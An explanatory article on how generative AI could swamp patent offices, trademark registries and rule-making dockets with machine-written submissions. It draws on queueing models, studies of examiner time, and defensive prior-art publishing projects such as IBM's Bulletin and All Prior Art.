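# Machine-Generated Floods of Filings, Disclosures and Comments at Patent Offices, Registries and Public Agencies

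## How patent offices, registries and agencies examine submissions

Patent offices, trademark registries and rule-making agencies employ trained staff to read documents from the public. Inventors file patent applications, companies apply to register brand names, and citizens and trade associations comment on draft regulations. Since the chatbot ChatGPT came out in late 2022, generative AI (software that writes text or makes images on request) has made these documents much easier to produce. This may lead to floods of machine-generated filings, technical disclosures and comments that arrive faster than people can examine them.

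Examination here means officially checking whether a submission meets legal requirements before it takes legal effect. The details differ by country. The United States is a convenient example because one office, the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), examines both patents and trademarks, and one statute sets the rule-making procedure for many federal agencies.

### One patent application

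Suppose an engineer has designed a bicycle lock that sounds an alarm when somebody tampers with it. A patent would let her stop others from making, using or selling that lock in the United States, generally until twenty years after she files. According to the USPTO's guide to the patent process, she must submit a written description, drawings if they are needed to understand the lock, a signed declaration of inventorship, and fees. The description must teach a skilled person to make and use the lock, a requirement patent lawyers call enablement.

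A patent application ends with its claims, which are numbered sentences that define what the applicant wants to own. Courts later use them to judge infringement. In an application for a bicycle lock, claim 1 might cover any bicycle lock with a shackle, a body and a vibration sensor that sets off an alarm. Claim 2 might cover the same lock with a sensor that turns on only when the shackle closes. Claim 1 would be worth more, but it is also easier to reject or invalidate because it covers more of what people have already made.

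An inventor in a hurry can start with a provisional application, a cheap filing that establishes a date and needs neither claims nor a declaration. The patent office does not examine it, and it lapses after twelve months. The inventor keeps its date only by filing a full application within that time, and only for what the provisional described in enough detail.

The full application joins a queue. Examiners generally take up applications in the order of filing, so her wait depends on how many other people got there first. When her turn comes, the examiner compares each claim with the prior art, which is everything made public before her filing date. That is a very wide net. The USPTO's general booklet on patents mentions trade-show demonstrations, lectures and YouTube videos alongside patents and printed publications, though it makes an exception for an inventor's own disclosures in the year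 before filing. The office's scientific library alone holds more than 40 million foreign patents. (Whether a particular obscure document counts is a legal question with its own tests.)

A patent claim has to be new and non-obvious. Suppose an inventor claims a bicycle lock with a shackle, a body, a vibration sensor and an alarm. If an old catalogue shows a bicycle lock with all four parts, her claim fails because it isn't new. Even if the catalogue shows only an alarmed padlock for garden sheds, the examiner can refuse the claim if the step from that padlock to her lock would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. A change of colour or size ordinarily isn't enough for a patent.

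The examiner usually responds to a patent application first with an office action, a letter that refuses at least some claims and gives the reasons. The USPTO allows relatively few applications as filed. The applicant normally has about three months to reply and must answer every objection. The applicant might drop a refused claim and fall back on another, but can't add anything that the original text did not contain. The examiner then rereads the application. A second refusal is usually final, after which the applicant can appeal to a panel of judges inside the office or pay for another round of examination. One filing therefore requires several rounds of reading, and the examiner has to write out reasons each time.

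The office also publishes most applications eighteen months after the earliest filing date, whether or not it grants a patent. From then on, the engineer's text is prior art, and examiners may have to search it when they assess someone else's application for a lock.

### A trademark and a proposed rule

A trademark is a word, name or symbol that shows buyers where goods come from. In the United States, a company that applies on the basis of existing use must supply a specimen, which is proof that the mark is in use in commerce. The USPTO's *Drawings and specimens as application requirements* lists as examples a photograph of a hangtag or packaging or, for services, a screenshot of a website with its address and the date of access. Businesses with real goods can easily meet this requirement, which used to be harder for applicants without them.

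An examining attorney then searches the register for conflicting marks and checks the rest of the application. The USPTO's *Application based on use of your trademark in commerce* gives a wait of six to nine months before an application reaches that attorney. If the attorney approves the mark, the office publishes it in a weekly gazette, and anyone who expects the registration to harm them has thirty days to oppose it. After registration, the owner must file new evidence of use before the end of the sixth year, and again every ten years, or lose the registration.

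Other countries base trademark ownership on filing. Business Victoria's *Trade marks in China*, an Australian state government's guide for exporters, describes China as a "first to file" system, where the owner is whoever applies first, even if somebody else used the mark earlier. This rewards trademark squatting, which means registering a mark without real use in order to sell it, block its owner or exploit the registration. It also pushes honest companies to file early and widely. The UK government's *Bad-Faith Trade Marks in China* recommends applying as early as possible, which it describes as the most effective protection. A registry like this can receive a great many filings for marks nobody uses, and this was possible long before chatbots existed.

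China has moved some way towards requiring trademarks to be used. Its revised Trademark Law, which passed in June 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, adds fines for bad-faith applicants and lets the authority, on its own initiative, cancel marks that have gone unused for three years (Xu, *China's 2026 Trademark Law revision*, 2026). But legislators dropped a 2023 draft's general requirement to use a mark in order to keep its registration (Loeb & Loeb, *China's 2026 Trademark Law Revision*, 2026), and the country remains first-to-file.

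Proposed rules work differently, since nobody is applying for anything. To issue a rule, such as a new limit on a pollutant, a US agency normally follows notice and comment. It publishes the proposed rule, takes written public comments, and then publishes the final rule with answers to the significant comments. The Supreme Court said in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments". Levin explains in an essay for the *Yale Law Journal*'s forum that courts had for decades treated missing answers as one sign among others that a rule was arbitrary, and that *Perez* made answering a procedural duty in its own right.

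Agencies consider the content of comments as well as their number, so in principle one well-informed comment can outweigh thousands that only state support or opposition. The assessment "is not simply how many for and how many against", according to the Federal Register's *New Submit a Formal Comment Feature* (2014), and agencies often group comments by concern and answer each group together. If a comment raises an important new issue, the agency can issue a supplemental proposal and ask for comments again.

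### Writing as a brake

The effort of writing limited how many submissions each of these institutions received, though no statute mentions it. Anyone who wanted to file fifty patent applications had to draft fifty descriptions or pay someone to do it, and anyone who wanted to send an agency fifty different comments had to think of fifty different things to say.

In *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (February 2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders argue that older systems "relied on the difficulty of writing and cognition to limit volume", and that generative AI overwhelms them because the people on the receiving end can't keep up. They list newspapers, academic journals, legislators' offices, courts, AI conferences and hiring departments as affected, but they give no counts, and the list doesn't include patent offices or trademark registries. Comment dockets are much more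 exposed than those two, which also charge fees and so never relied on effort alone to limit volume.

Clarkesworld, an American science fiction magazine that takes submissions from anyone and pays 12 cents a word, normally received about 1,100 stories a month, according to Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions* (2023). By noon on 20 February 2023 it had received 700 legitimate submissions and 500 machine-written ones that month, and its editor, Neil Clarke, closed submissions. He told NPR Illinois that the total was on track to reach double the usual by the end of the month. He blamed "side hustle" promoters with large online followings, who were sharing lists of magazines that pay. Few of these submitters were trying to become writers; they wanted the payment, and chatbots made it worth trying. AI was not the only cause, as Clarke had noticed a rise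 in spam since the early days of the pandemic, he wrote that month in *A Concerning Trend* (2023).

*Clarkesworld* reopened in March 2023 with an automated check that diverts suspicious stories into a separate queue, which Clarke, its editor, reads himself. The check doesn't save time overall, and he says it has added substantially to his own work. But it lets the volunteers and editors concentrate on the other submissions, and by his account it has carried the magazine through surges significantly worse than the one that shut it down. In *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (2026), Clarke reported 14,805 submissions for the year, excluding those that led to bans, an increase of about 130 a month. The number of stories he suspected were machine-written but couldn't prove also rose by about 130 a month, so suspicious stories would account for roughly all of the growth. That count depends on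 one experienced editor's judgement, and he keeps his method secret so that spammers can't get round it.

A patent office can't copy most of what Clarke does. He can reject a story without giving a reason, ban its author, or close submissions for a month. An examiner who refuses a claim has to explain why and then deal with the reply. If an agency ignores a significant comment, anyone challenging the rule in court can use that against it. These duties make the procedures fair, but they also make every submission more work to handle, including the worthless ones.

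### What extra volume does

Examination load is the number of submissions multiplied by the reviewer time each one needs. Extra text can increase either factor, and the harm differs between procedures.

If a patent application takes an examiner twenty hours (an invented figure), one more application adds twenty hours of work to the queue, and everyone behind it waits that much longer. The backlog, meaning submissions received but not yet examined, grows whenever filings arrive faster than examiners can finish them.

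Machine-generated publications add to examiners' work during searches. Suppose somebody posts a machine-written technical description online and never files anything. The queue of applications gets no longer, but if the text turns up in searches for the next 300 applications in its field, and each examiner needs five minutes to see that it is irrelevant, it takes up 25 hours, more than the extra filing did. Charts of filings don't show that time. How much time is lost in practice depends on how well search tools rank junk below relevant results, and on how closely the junk resembles real technical descriptions.

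An agency must read the public comments on a proposed rule and respond to the significant ones before it can finalize the rule. The variety of the comments matters more than their number. Fifty thousand copies of the same letter need only one set of answers, but two thousand letters that each make a different, plausible technical objection take far more work, because staff must decide which objections are significant. Producing that much variety used to require two thousand people with something to say, or a lobbyist willing to write all the letters.

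In *Ticking the Boxes*, a post on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, the lawyer Tara Aida argues that the comment procedure uses the written word as a proxy for intellectual engagement. She worries that an agency could let a model draft its answers and so appear to have weighed comments that no official really read. A long, specific comment is also weaker evidence than it used to be that somebody cared about the rule.

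A rise in submissions isn't proof of abuse. Drafting a patent application takes legal and technical knowledge that most inventors don't have, and the USPTO says in its guide that inventors who file without a professional might not get all the protection they could. Most hire one, at fees the office doesn't regulate. A network of volunteer lawyers helps people who can't afford those fees, but applicants must meet financial and other criteria. A chatbot that turns an engineer's notes into a passable first draft is useful to people who can't afford a lawyer. Schneier and Sanders make the same point about letters to legislators and about scientists whose first language isn't English. The rich have always been able to hire writers, and they think it good that others now have something similar. They object when a lobbyist generates many letters and passes them off as the opinions of many individuals.

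Five hundred extra applications from first-time inventors and five hundred from one person with a script look the same in an annual total. Telling them apart requires evidence about individual cases, such as whether the applicant ever replied to the first office action or, for public comments, whether the person named on the comment knows it exists.

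## What happens when submissions outgrow the capacity to examine them

An office runs into trouble when its submissions take more time to examine than its examiners have. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the volume of submissions in a given period, L is the reviewer time per submission, and C is the reviewer time available in that period. Naito has in mind patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone may submit, a person has to answer for the decision, and no mechanical test can settle whether a submission is sound.

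Suppose an office receives 500,000 applications in a year and each needs 20 hours of examination (this office and those in the worked examples below are invented). It needs 10 million examiner hours. If it has only 8 million, it can examine 400,000 applications properly and leave 100,000 waiting, or it can give all of them 16 hours each. The first choice produces a visible backlog, while the second keeps the queue short and leaves outsiders little way of noticing that examinations have become shorter.

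### How long an office has

Naito assumes that load grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount. Hiring adds at best a steady number of examiners a year, on this view, whereas AI-assisted filings can keep growing in proportion to a total that is already larger. If W₀ is today's load and g its annual growth rate, the load after t years is W₀(1 + g)^t. If C₀ is today's capacity and the office adds a fraction a of it every year, capacity after t years is C₀(1 + at). The two meet when

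(1 + g)^t = s(1 + at)

where s = C₀/W₀ is the slack, the number of times today's load fits into today's capacity. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

t = [ln s + ln(1 + at)] / ln(1 + g)

If an office has twice the capacity it needs (s = 2), submissions grow 30% a year and it hires no one, submissions will exceed its capacity after ln 2 / ln 1.3, or 2.6 years. If it adds 15% of its original capacity every year, this takes about 4.7 years. More hiring delays it further, but as long as g stays above zero, submissions will eventually exceed capacity, because compound growth overtakes any linear increase.

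If the office doubles its capacity overnight and then stops hiring, it delays overload by 2.6 years, the time the load takes to double at 30% annual growth. The delay is the same however much slack the office started with. A second doubling adds another 2.6 years at twice the cost of the first. Even a screening tool that permanently disposed of 95% of submissions without using any reviewer time would only delay overload by 11.4 years (ln 20 / ln 1.3), because the remaining 5% would by then have grown back to the old level.

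Slower growth multiplies the time left, whereas a one-off gain adds a fixed number of years. If growth falls from 30% to 15%, the load takes about 1.9 times as long to reach any given level. The table applies the formula to two offices with fixed capacity, one with a slack of 2 and the other with a slack of 4.

| Measure taken now | Years to overload, slack of 2 | Years to overload, slack of 4 |
|---|---|---|
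| None (30% growth) | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| Double capacity | 5.3 | 7.9 |
| Cut load by 95% for good | 14.1 | 16.7 |
| Halve growth to 15% | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| Cut growth to 5% | 14.2 | 28.4 |
| Stop growth | never | never |

For the office with less slack, doubling capacity is slightly better than halving growth. An office with less than about three years before it is overloaded gains more from the extra examiners. One that is already overloaded gets no immediate relief from slower growth and has to find capacity or shed cases first. Over longer periods Naito is right that only the growth rate matters, which is why the paper proposes capping the load that submitters can put into review.

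Examination workload grows with both the number of filings and the time each one takes. If filings rise by 15% a year and each one takes 13% longer to examine, the workload rises by 30%. A limit on the number of filings stops only the growth in volume. Naito expects applicants under such a limit to put more claims and pages into each filing, which takes little effort with a language model.

### A longer queue

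Little's law, a result from queueing theory, makes the visible failure easier to measure. The average number of items in a system equals the average rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one spends there. John Little published a proof in 1961 and gives a very short one in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (2011). Each case adds one day of waiting for every day it is in the queue. So if an office had an average of 10 cases in its queue over 100 days, its cases waited a combined 1,000 days, and if 50 cases passed through, they waited an average of 20 days each.

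By Little's law, an office with 800,000 cases waiting that receives and finishes 500,000 a year has an average wait of 1.6 years. The law holds for any order of service and for uneven arrivals, but Little points out that it describes what has happened in a period and does not forecast. A new applicant can expect to wait 1.6 years if the office takes cases in order of filing and keeps up its pace.

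Suppose filings at this office jump to 650,000 a year while examiners still finish 500,000. The queue then grows by 150,000 cases a year, and the wait by about 0.3 years. After five years, 1.55 million cases are waiting, and a new one will take 3.1 years. If filings then drop back to 500,000, the wait stays at 3.1 years, because the office finishes only as many cases as it receives. Getting back to the original wait would take years of finishing more cases than the office receives.

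Delay can also build up before load reaches capacity, because submissions arrive unevenly. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026), a model of journal review, uses the standard formula for a single queue, in which the average time in review is 1 divided by the gap between capacity and arrivals. A journal that can handle 100 papers a month and receives 95 takes about six days on average. At 99 papers it takes a month. The inequality V × L ≤ C holds in both cases, so an office that waits for it to fail has waited too long. (An office with a queue of a year or more is well past this stage.)

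A long queue of patent applications makes it hard for companies to license inventions, because nobody knows whether a patent will issue, and it leaves competitors unsure what they are free to make. But applicants at least notice the delay and complain, and the office can publish the length of the queue.

### Less scrutiny per case

Hidden failure is harder to spot because the usual statistics can improve while it happens. Suppose 100,000 applications arrive and 30,000 of them deserve refusal. If examiners catch 90% of those, they refuse 27,000 and wrongly grant 3,000. If filings then double in the same proportions and hurried examiners catch only 80%, refusals rise to 48,000, which looks like vigilance, but wrongful grants quadruple to 12,000. Naito makes the general point that institutions respond to the errors they catch, while the ones they miss do not appear in their figures.

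The best evidence that examiners behave like this predates generative AI. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used the fact that the USPTO expects examiners to work faster as they rise through the pay grades. Each promotion cuts their hours per application by roughly 10 to 15%. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, a junior examiner (GS-7) had 45.1 hours per application and a senior examiner (GS-14) had 23.4. In compound tools, one of the simplest fields, the figures were 19.7 and 10.2.

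The two researchers collected records of 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onwards that had reached a final outcome by July 2012. They obtained staff rosters through freedom of information requests and used them to work out the rank of about 9,000 examiners. They then compared each examiner before and after promotion. Comparing senior with junior staff would have been misleading, since the people who stay and win promotion may have been more generous all along. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners shouldn't have been getting easier ones, and the researchers found little sign that they were when they checked applicants' size and earlier foreign filings.

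Grant rates rose with every promotion. At GS-14, with about half the hours, an examiner's grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher than at GS-7, or 10.3 points higher when Frakes and Wasserman allowed separately for years of experience. Both effects are large relative to the overall grant rate of 68%. Examiners also based a smaller share of their refusals on obviousness, which takes especially long to argue because the examiner has to piece together several documents. That share fell by about five points from an average of 45%. Examiners supplied a smaller share of the prior art cited in granted patents, a crude sign that they were searching less.

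Patent law pushes errors toward granting, because an applicant is entitled to a patent unless the office gives a reason to refuse it. An examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason has to grant the patent.

Frakes and Wasserman checked whether promoted examiners had simply become better at recognizing good applications. They looked at US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Both foreign offices allowed 44% of these inventions. The rate was 7 percentage points lower for US patents granted by GS-14 examiners than for those granted by GS-7 examiners. So the extra patents were weaker on average, though a foreign refusal is only a rough proxy and doesn't prove that any particular US patent is invalid.

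A more serious objection is that the top promotions also free examiners from supervision, which might make them careless. Frakes and Wasserman answer that grant rates also rose at the lower promotions, where formal oversight stayed the same. Rates tended to jump on promotion and then drift down within the grade, by over 5 points for examiners who stayed at GS-14 for nine years or more. That pattern fits examiners learning to cope with less time better than it fits carelessness. The time explanation is therefore stronger, although supervisors may also informally relax their oversight at the lower grades. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had the hours allotted at GS-7.

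These examiners had less time because they were promoted, not because filings surged. The USPTO's time allotments had barely changed since 1976, apart from two extra hours per application in 2010. Under such a system, extra filings lengthen the queue, and scrutiny drops only if managers cut the hours. But if applications get longer while the allotment stays the same, scrutiny per page falls without anyone deciding that it should.

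The closest evidence on an actual flood comes from American courts. Starting in 2002, a surge of cases from a single federal agency reached the federal appeals courts. Two courts received most of these cases, and their caseloads rose by more than 40%. Huang (2011) found in *Lightened Scrutiny* that those two courts began to overrule lower courts less often in ordinary civil appeals, so the burden of the surge fell on litigants who had no part in it.

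Managers influence whether an overloaded office builds up a backlog or examines less carefully. A backlog is easy to count, but measuring the quality of examination takes a study like the one above. Frakes and Wasserman note that in 2008 the USPTO named cutting its waiting time and backlog as its "biggest challenge", and they suggest that an office with this priority may set examination hours too low. In the model in *Patent Office Governance and Patent System Quality* (Picard and van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie, 2011), a self-funded office that tries to maximize the number of applications examines at lower quality than one that maximizes social welfare.

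### Weak examination attracts weak applications

Naito's model takes growth in filings as given, and the office has to cope with it. In *Patent Office in Innovation Policy* (Caillaud and Duchêne, 2009), firms choose whether to apply. They know how good their inventions are, but examiners sometimes miss prior art that would disqualify a weak one, and do so more often when the office is busy. A firm with a weak invention applies whenever the chance of a mistaken grant, multiplied by the value of the patent, exceeds the fee.

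If a patent is worth $20,000 and applying costs $2,000, filing a weak application is profitable on average once examiners miss the decisive document more than one time in ten. Suppose they normally miss it one time in twenty. Few people then file weak applications, so examiners have time and the error rate stays low. If a temporary surge in filings pushes the error rate to 12%, weak applications become profitable, and they may keep examiners busy enough to hold the rate above 10% after the surge ends. An office can therefore settle into either state with the same fee and legal standard. Caillaud and Duchêne conclude that small adjustments to fees or standards may not be enough to move it from the high-error state to the low-error one.

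Their paper predates generative AI and counts only the fee, but drafting costs should work the same way. If a chatbot cuts the total cost of applying from $2,000 to $1,000, a weak application is worth filing at an error rate of one in twenty, the rate the office in the example started with. This makes me-too filings more of a threat than Naito's model implies. It also suggests a limit to the flood, because firms run out of projects that are worth even the fee. No one has estimated these thresholds for a real office.

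### Where Naito's model is weakest

Naito acknowledges that the inequality is uncalibrated. Nobody has measured C for a patent office, and L varies with the field and the application. In a simulation with assumed ranges, offices that rely only on more reviewers and better tools become overloaded after a median of five years. The simulation starts them at 10 to 50% of capacity, which is hard to reconcile with the long queues patent offices already have. It assumes that volume grows by 10 to 27% a year, based on a finding that researchers who adopted language models posted 23.7 to 89.3% more preprints. That was a one-time jump, which Naito spreads over a few years of adoption. There is no direct evidence for the assumed growth in time per item. If that growth is zero, a cap on the number of filings is enough to prevent overload for the full 30 years simulated.

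Compound growth of 30% a year is also a demanding assumption, since it means twenty times the load after 11.4 years. Caillaud and Duchêne report that yearly US patent applications rose from 175,000 in 1990 to 380,000 in 2005, or about 5% a year. At that pace, doubling capacity covers about 13 years of growth, long enough to train a generation of examiners. But they also describe an office that fell behind despite aggressive hiring and a growing budget, so an office can get into trouble with growth below 30%.

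The result depends most on the assumption that capacity grows linearly. If capacity instead compounds at a rate h, the time to overload becomes ln s / [ln(1 + g) − ln(1 + h)]. With a slack of 2 and load growing 30% a year, overload comes after 4.1 years if capacity grows 10% a year and after 8.7 years if it grows 20%. If capacity also grows 30%, overload never comes. An office whose fees cover its costs could in principle hire in proportion to its filings, with a delay for training, but an agency that reads public comments for free has no such income.

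AI could have the same effect, and the argument is most open to doubt here. Naito treats AI tools for reviewers as a limited, one-time boost because a person must still verify their output. But tools that keep improving could cut the time per item year after year, just as they cut the cost of drafting. The outcome would then depend on whether reviewing or drafting improves faster, which can't be determined from the algebra.

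Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, work out what such tools would have to achieve. In their model, AI produces a draft, a person checks it, and some errors slip through and come back later as extra work. An overloaded team recovers only if checking plus expected rework takes less human time than doing the job by hand, and if a large enough share of the work goes through the AI route. The office with 500,000 applications at 20 hours each and 8 million hours available needs to get its average below 16 hours. If checking takes 8 hours and one case in ten comes back for 40 hours of repairs, the AI route takes 12 hours per application, and the office has to send more than half of its applications that way. If three in ten come back, the AI route takes 20 hours and the tool doesn't help, no matter how fast it drafts.

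An AI tool can lengthen a queue even when it cuts the average review time, if its rare failures take a long time to repair. Suppose a reviewer receives one application every 50 hours on average, at random intervals, and always takes 20 hours to review it. By Bartolucci and Vivo's formula, an application waits an average of 6.7 hours before review starts. If an AI tool cuts nine cases in ten to 5 hours but lengthens the tenth to 100, the average review time falls to 14.5 hours but the average wait rises to 14.4. When applications arrive every 21 hours on average, the same tool cuts the wait from 200 hours to about 79. The busiest offices therefore have the most to gain, even from a tool that sometimes fails badly.

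Offices with the longest queues also have the most reason to stop checking AI drafts. Bartolucci and Vivo show that as the queue grows, a rational reviewer examines fewer drafts and spends less time on each, because every hour of checking delays everything else. In a patent office, much of the rework would never come back to the examiner, because a wrongly granted patent usually causes trouble years later, for competitors and courts. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving every examiner the review time allotted to GS-7 examiners would save more in litigation than it would add to the office's payroll, but the office would not receive those savings.

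## Publishing machine-written inventions to block patents

Companies were adding to the prior art on purpose long before generative AI. A firm that publishes an invention instead of patenting it lets competitors use the idea, but also stops them from patenting it, so the firm can keep using it without risking a lawsuit. Patent lawyers call this defensive disclosure.

### Defensive disclosure before AI

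IBM ran the best-documented defensive publishing programme. Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings (2012), in *Defensive Disclosure under Antitrust Enforcement*, trace it to a 1956 antitrust settlement that required IBM to license its patents to anyone who applied in writing. This made IBM's patents worth much less, but the company still needed to stop others from patenting its inventions. In 1958 it launched the *IBM Technical Disclosure Bulletin*, a journal of short technical descriptions aimed at the US patent office.

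IBM disclosed 119 inventions in the Bulletin's first year and sent 378 for patenting. Disclosures peaked at 4,229 in 1990, when IBM patented only about one in five of the inventions its researchers reported. The programme then shrank as antitrust pressure eased and IBM turned to licensing, which brought in $30 million in 1992 and $1.5 billion by 2000.

Many disclosures came from successful inventors. Those with at least one very highly cited patent made up 9.5% of the people who disclosed and contributed 21.5% of the disclosures. Committees of technical and legal staff decided whether to patent each invention, disclose it or do nothing. Even in 1990, when the Bulletin took in about 12 inventions a day, each had an inventor who understood it and colleagues who had looked at it. IT Jungle (2009) reported that IBM still planned to publish about 3,000 inventions in 2009.

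Firms without a journal of their own could pay for space in *Research Disclosure*, a monthly that has sent its issues to patent offices since the 1960s. *Looking for Innovation Beyond the Patent System* (Ganglmair and Kann, 2025) puts the price of a 600-word disclosure since 1985 at roughly £75 to £100 in 2005 money. Since 2001 the journal has been on an international list of literature that patent offices must check. The paper also finds that many of the journal's disclosures came out before the most similar patents were filed, so they were useful to examiners who read them. Online repositories such as IP.com and Technical Disclosure Commons now provide much the same service.

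The US patent office ran its own scheme, in which applicants could waive their rights and have an abstract published. It produced about 5,002 publications in twenty years, according to The Patent Librarian's *U.S. Defensive Publications and Statutory Invention Registrations*.

### From one claim to thousands

Software can produce disclosures without an invention to start from. *Patents in an Era of Infinite Monkeys and Artificial Intelligence* (Hattenbach and Glucoft, 2015) describes how the French company Cloem did this. A customer supplied a seed claim, and the software replaced its terms with narrower terms, parts of the thing named, or opposites. In the earlier bicycle lock example, the shackle might become a cable or a chain, and the alarm might become a siren or a message to the owner's phone. Ten alternatives for each of the lock's four parts would give 10,000 locks. Cloem's software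 could make tens of thousands of variants, many of them nonsense, from an initial set of claims.

The last step is to date the texts and put them online. Cloem's publications could each have a permanent web address. The patent application *Methods and systems of handling patent claims* covers turning one claim into many, timestamping the results and giving each its own electronic address.

According to *The Library of Babel for Prior Art* (Yordy, 2021), Cloem sold the publishing of machine-written inventions as a service, which worked best for software and mechanical inventions. Techdirt's *Patent Not Sufficiently Broad or Generic* (2015) called it a system built for abuse. Cloem replied that the technology was neutral and could be used for offence or defence. Neither Yordy nor Hattenbach and Glucoft give a figure for how much Cloem's customers published.

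### All Prior Art and All The Claims

The artist and engineer Alexander Reben took a cruder approach and gave the results away. His website All Prior Art, which went up in 2016, set out to publish every possible new idea before anyone could patent it. Rutkin, in *Computer generates all possible ideas to beat patent trolls*, reported that his software extracted sentences from US patent documents, spliced them together and came up with 2.5 million ideas in three days. (Patent trolls are firms that make money by suing over patents they don't use.)

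*Procedurally Generated Prior Art* (Schneider, 2022) reproduces one of the texts. It begins by describing a wearable gadget with a battery in its strap, moves on to treating soil against pests, and ends with instructions for crimping a battery case. The text's title starts with a number that records when it went online. On the site's All Prior Art page, Reben concedes that most of the inventions will be nonsensical, but argues that publishing costs so little that he can put out millions, a few of which may be valid.

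Nobody seems sure how much the site published. Schneider counted more than 570 million texts by March 2022, while an essay on Live in the Future (2026) gives about 107,000 paragraphs. The larger number is feasible, since *Computer Generated Prior Art*, a post by the law firm Nutter, puts the software's speed at about 36,000 ideas a minute, which would produce 570 million in eleven days. The smaller number is well below what Reben reportedly made in the first three days, so it may cover only part of the output.

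Reben's second site, All The Claims, recombined the language of patent claims. He explained in the MetaFilter discussion thread *All Prior Art* (2016) that lawyers had questioned whether the first site's texts taught a reader enough to count as prior art, and that he hoped claim language would do better. A patent lawyer in the same thread objected that anyone looking for an old document could search the original patents, which contain the same words in an order that makes sense.

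As of March 2022, no federal court opinion on prior art had cited either site, according to Schneider. His check didn't cover examiners' office actions, where most prior art gets used, but none of the lawyers who discuss the sites gives an example of an examiner relying on them. Daniel Nazer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, doubted from the start that examiners would. He told NPR's *Can Silly Patents Help Fight Frivolous Lawsuits* (2016) that examiners tend to look in narrow places such as technical journals.

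### How far brute force can go

Reben admitted to The Daily Dot that publishing all prior art is a "practical impossibility", but he thought a company with more computing power could cover much of a single topic, such as shoes. For example, a template with ten blanks and 20 options for each gives 20^10, or about 10^13, different texts. At 36,000 a minute, the software would need about 540 years to generate them all. With five blanks, there would be 3.2 million texts, which would take about an hour and a half.

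The most ambitious successor, All the Patents, has the same problem. It is a project of Damien Riehl, a lawyer, and Mike Bommarito, co-founder of the legal data company 273 Ventures. According to *How It Works*, they plan to collect every patent, split out the claims, use a language model to group claims with similar meanings, and publish every possible combination. Ten million claims would make 50 trillion pairs, before anyone combined three. The project gives no count of what it has published, and "every possible combination" can't be literally true.

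A language model costs more per text than splicing sentences, but it's still cheap. If a one-page disclosure has 500 words, or about 670 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the model costs $10 per million tokens of output, a million disclosures cost about $6,700, or two-thirds of a cent each, plus a little for the prompts. If the model produces ten tokens of reasoning for every token it keeps, the cost rises to about $74,000. Publishing the same million pages in *Research Disclosure*, at £100 each, would have cost £100 million.

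Hosting costs even less. A million such pages take up about 3 gigabytes. In *Ten Thousand AI Systems Typing on Keyboards*, Villasenor found a cloud server with 2,040 gigabytes of temporary storage for about $460 a month in late 2023.

The main expense is checking the disclosures. An engineer who spent five minutes on each of a million disclosures would need over 80,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work. Anyone who publishes that many will therefore publish most of them unread.

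### What this does to a search

Suppose an examiner's search for prior art on a bicycle lock returns 200 documents, of which 20 are relevant. Somebody then publishes 2,000 machine-written texts about locks that all match the search, and 20 of them are relevant. The search now returns 2,200 documents, of which 40 are relevant, so the relevant share falls from 10% to 1.8%. At two minutes per document, the examiner would need 73 hours to read everything, up from under seven hours.

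No examiner has 73 hours, and one who reads 200 results in random order and then stops finds about four relevant documents instead of 20. If a particular old catalogue would have settled the case, the examiner now has a one in eleven chance of reaching it.

Real search tools put the closest matches first, so this is close to a worst case. Examiners can exclude a site like All Prior Art if all the junk is there. They also need only one good document to refuse a claim, so the 20 extra relevant texts might even help. The damage would be greatest if the texts were scattered over many ordinary-looking sites.

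### What current models can write

Reben's texts were easy to ignore because they stopped making sense within two sentences. Yordy, writing before ChatGPT, expected that problem to go away. *PatentWriter* (2025) gave six language models the first claim of a patent, asked for an abstract, and found that modern models could write faithful ones in the right style. That only tests whether a model can summarize an invention somebody else has supplied. But AI models have since proved new results in mathematics, which is good evidence that machines can do more than rearrange what people have written.

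The closest thing to a current example is Live in the Future's *Defensive Prior Art* (2026), a small series of patent-style disclosures that began on 31 March 2026 and had reached number 24 by 29 April. Most have ten claims and a dozen or more references. One describes using a microphone to predict sewer blockages from the sound of household water draining. Another describes estimating how much refrigerant an air conditioner has left from the current in its power cable, supposedly to within 5%. Both ideas are coherent, and an engineer could try to build them, but the 5% figure can't be checked until someone does. The site also explains how to set up an AI agent that writes and publishes a new disclosure every day.

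In the search example, if 1,000 of the 2,000 new lock texts were relevant, the relevant share would rise from 10% to 46%, and the examiner would be better off. If the new texts were fluent but wrong, they would be worse for the examiner than gibberish, who could dismiss in seconds a paragraph that jumps from watch straps to soil but would need much longer to dismiss a plausible sensor that wouldn't work. The effect of a flood of disclosures therefore depends mostly on how many of them are correct, and nobody has measured that.

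Nobody has documented a flood either. The US patent office took the possibility seriously enough to ask for public comments in 2024 on how generative AI affects prior art (Crouch, 2024), but few mass-disclosure projects from 2025 and 2026 are documented. Live in the Future publishes about one text a day, less than a tenth of IBM's pace in 1990. Some machine-written disclosures may be going unnoticed, because *Research Disclosure* has accepted anonymous submissions since 1968 and a company has no reason to advertise how it wrote them.

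### Who would want to do this

Reben and the founders of All the Patents say they want to keep ideas free for everyone. Riehl and Bommarito also worry that AI will swamp patent offices with trivial recombinations of old claims, and they hope to get the recombinations on record first. *Automated Generation of Timestamped Patent Abstracts at Scale to Outsmart Patent-Trolls*, by Hamborg, Elmaghraby and colleagues at the University of Konstanz, proposes generating large numbers of obvious patent abstracts for a similar reason. Such projects are hard to fund because one publisher pays for a benefit that everyone shares.

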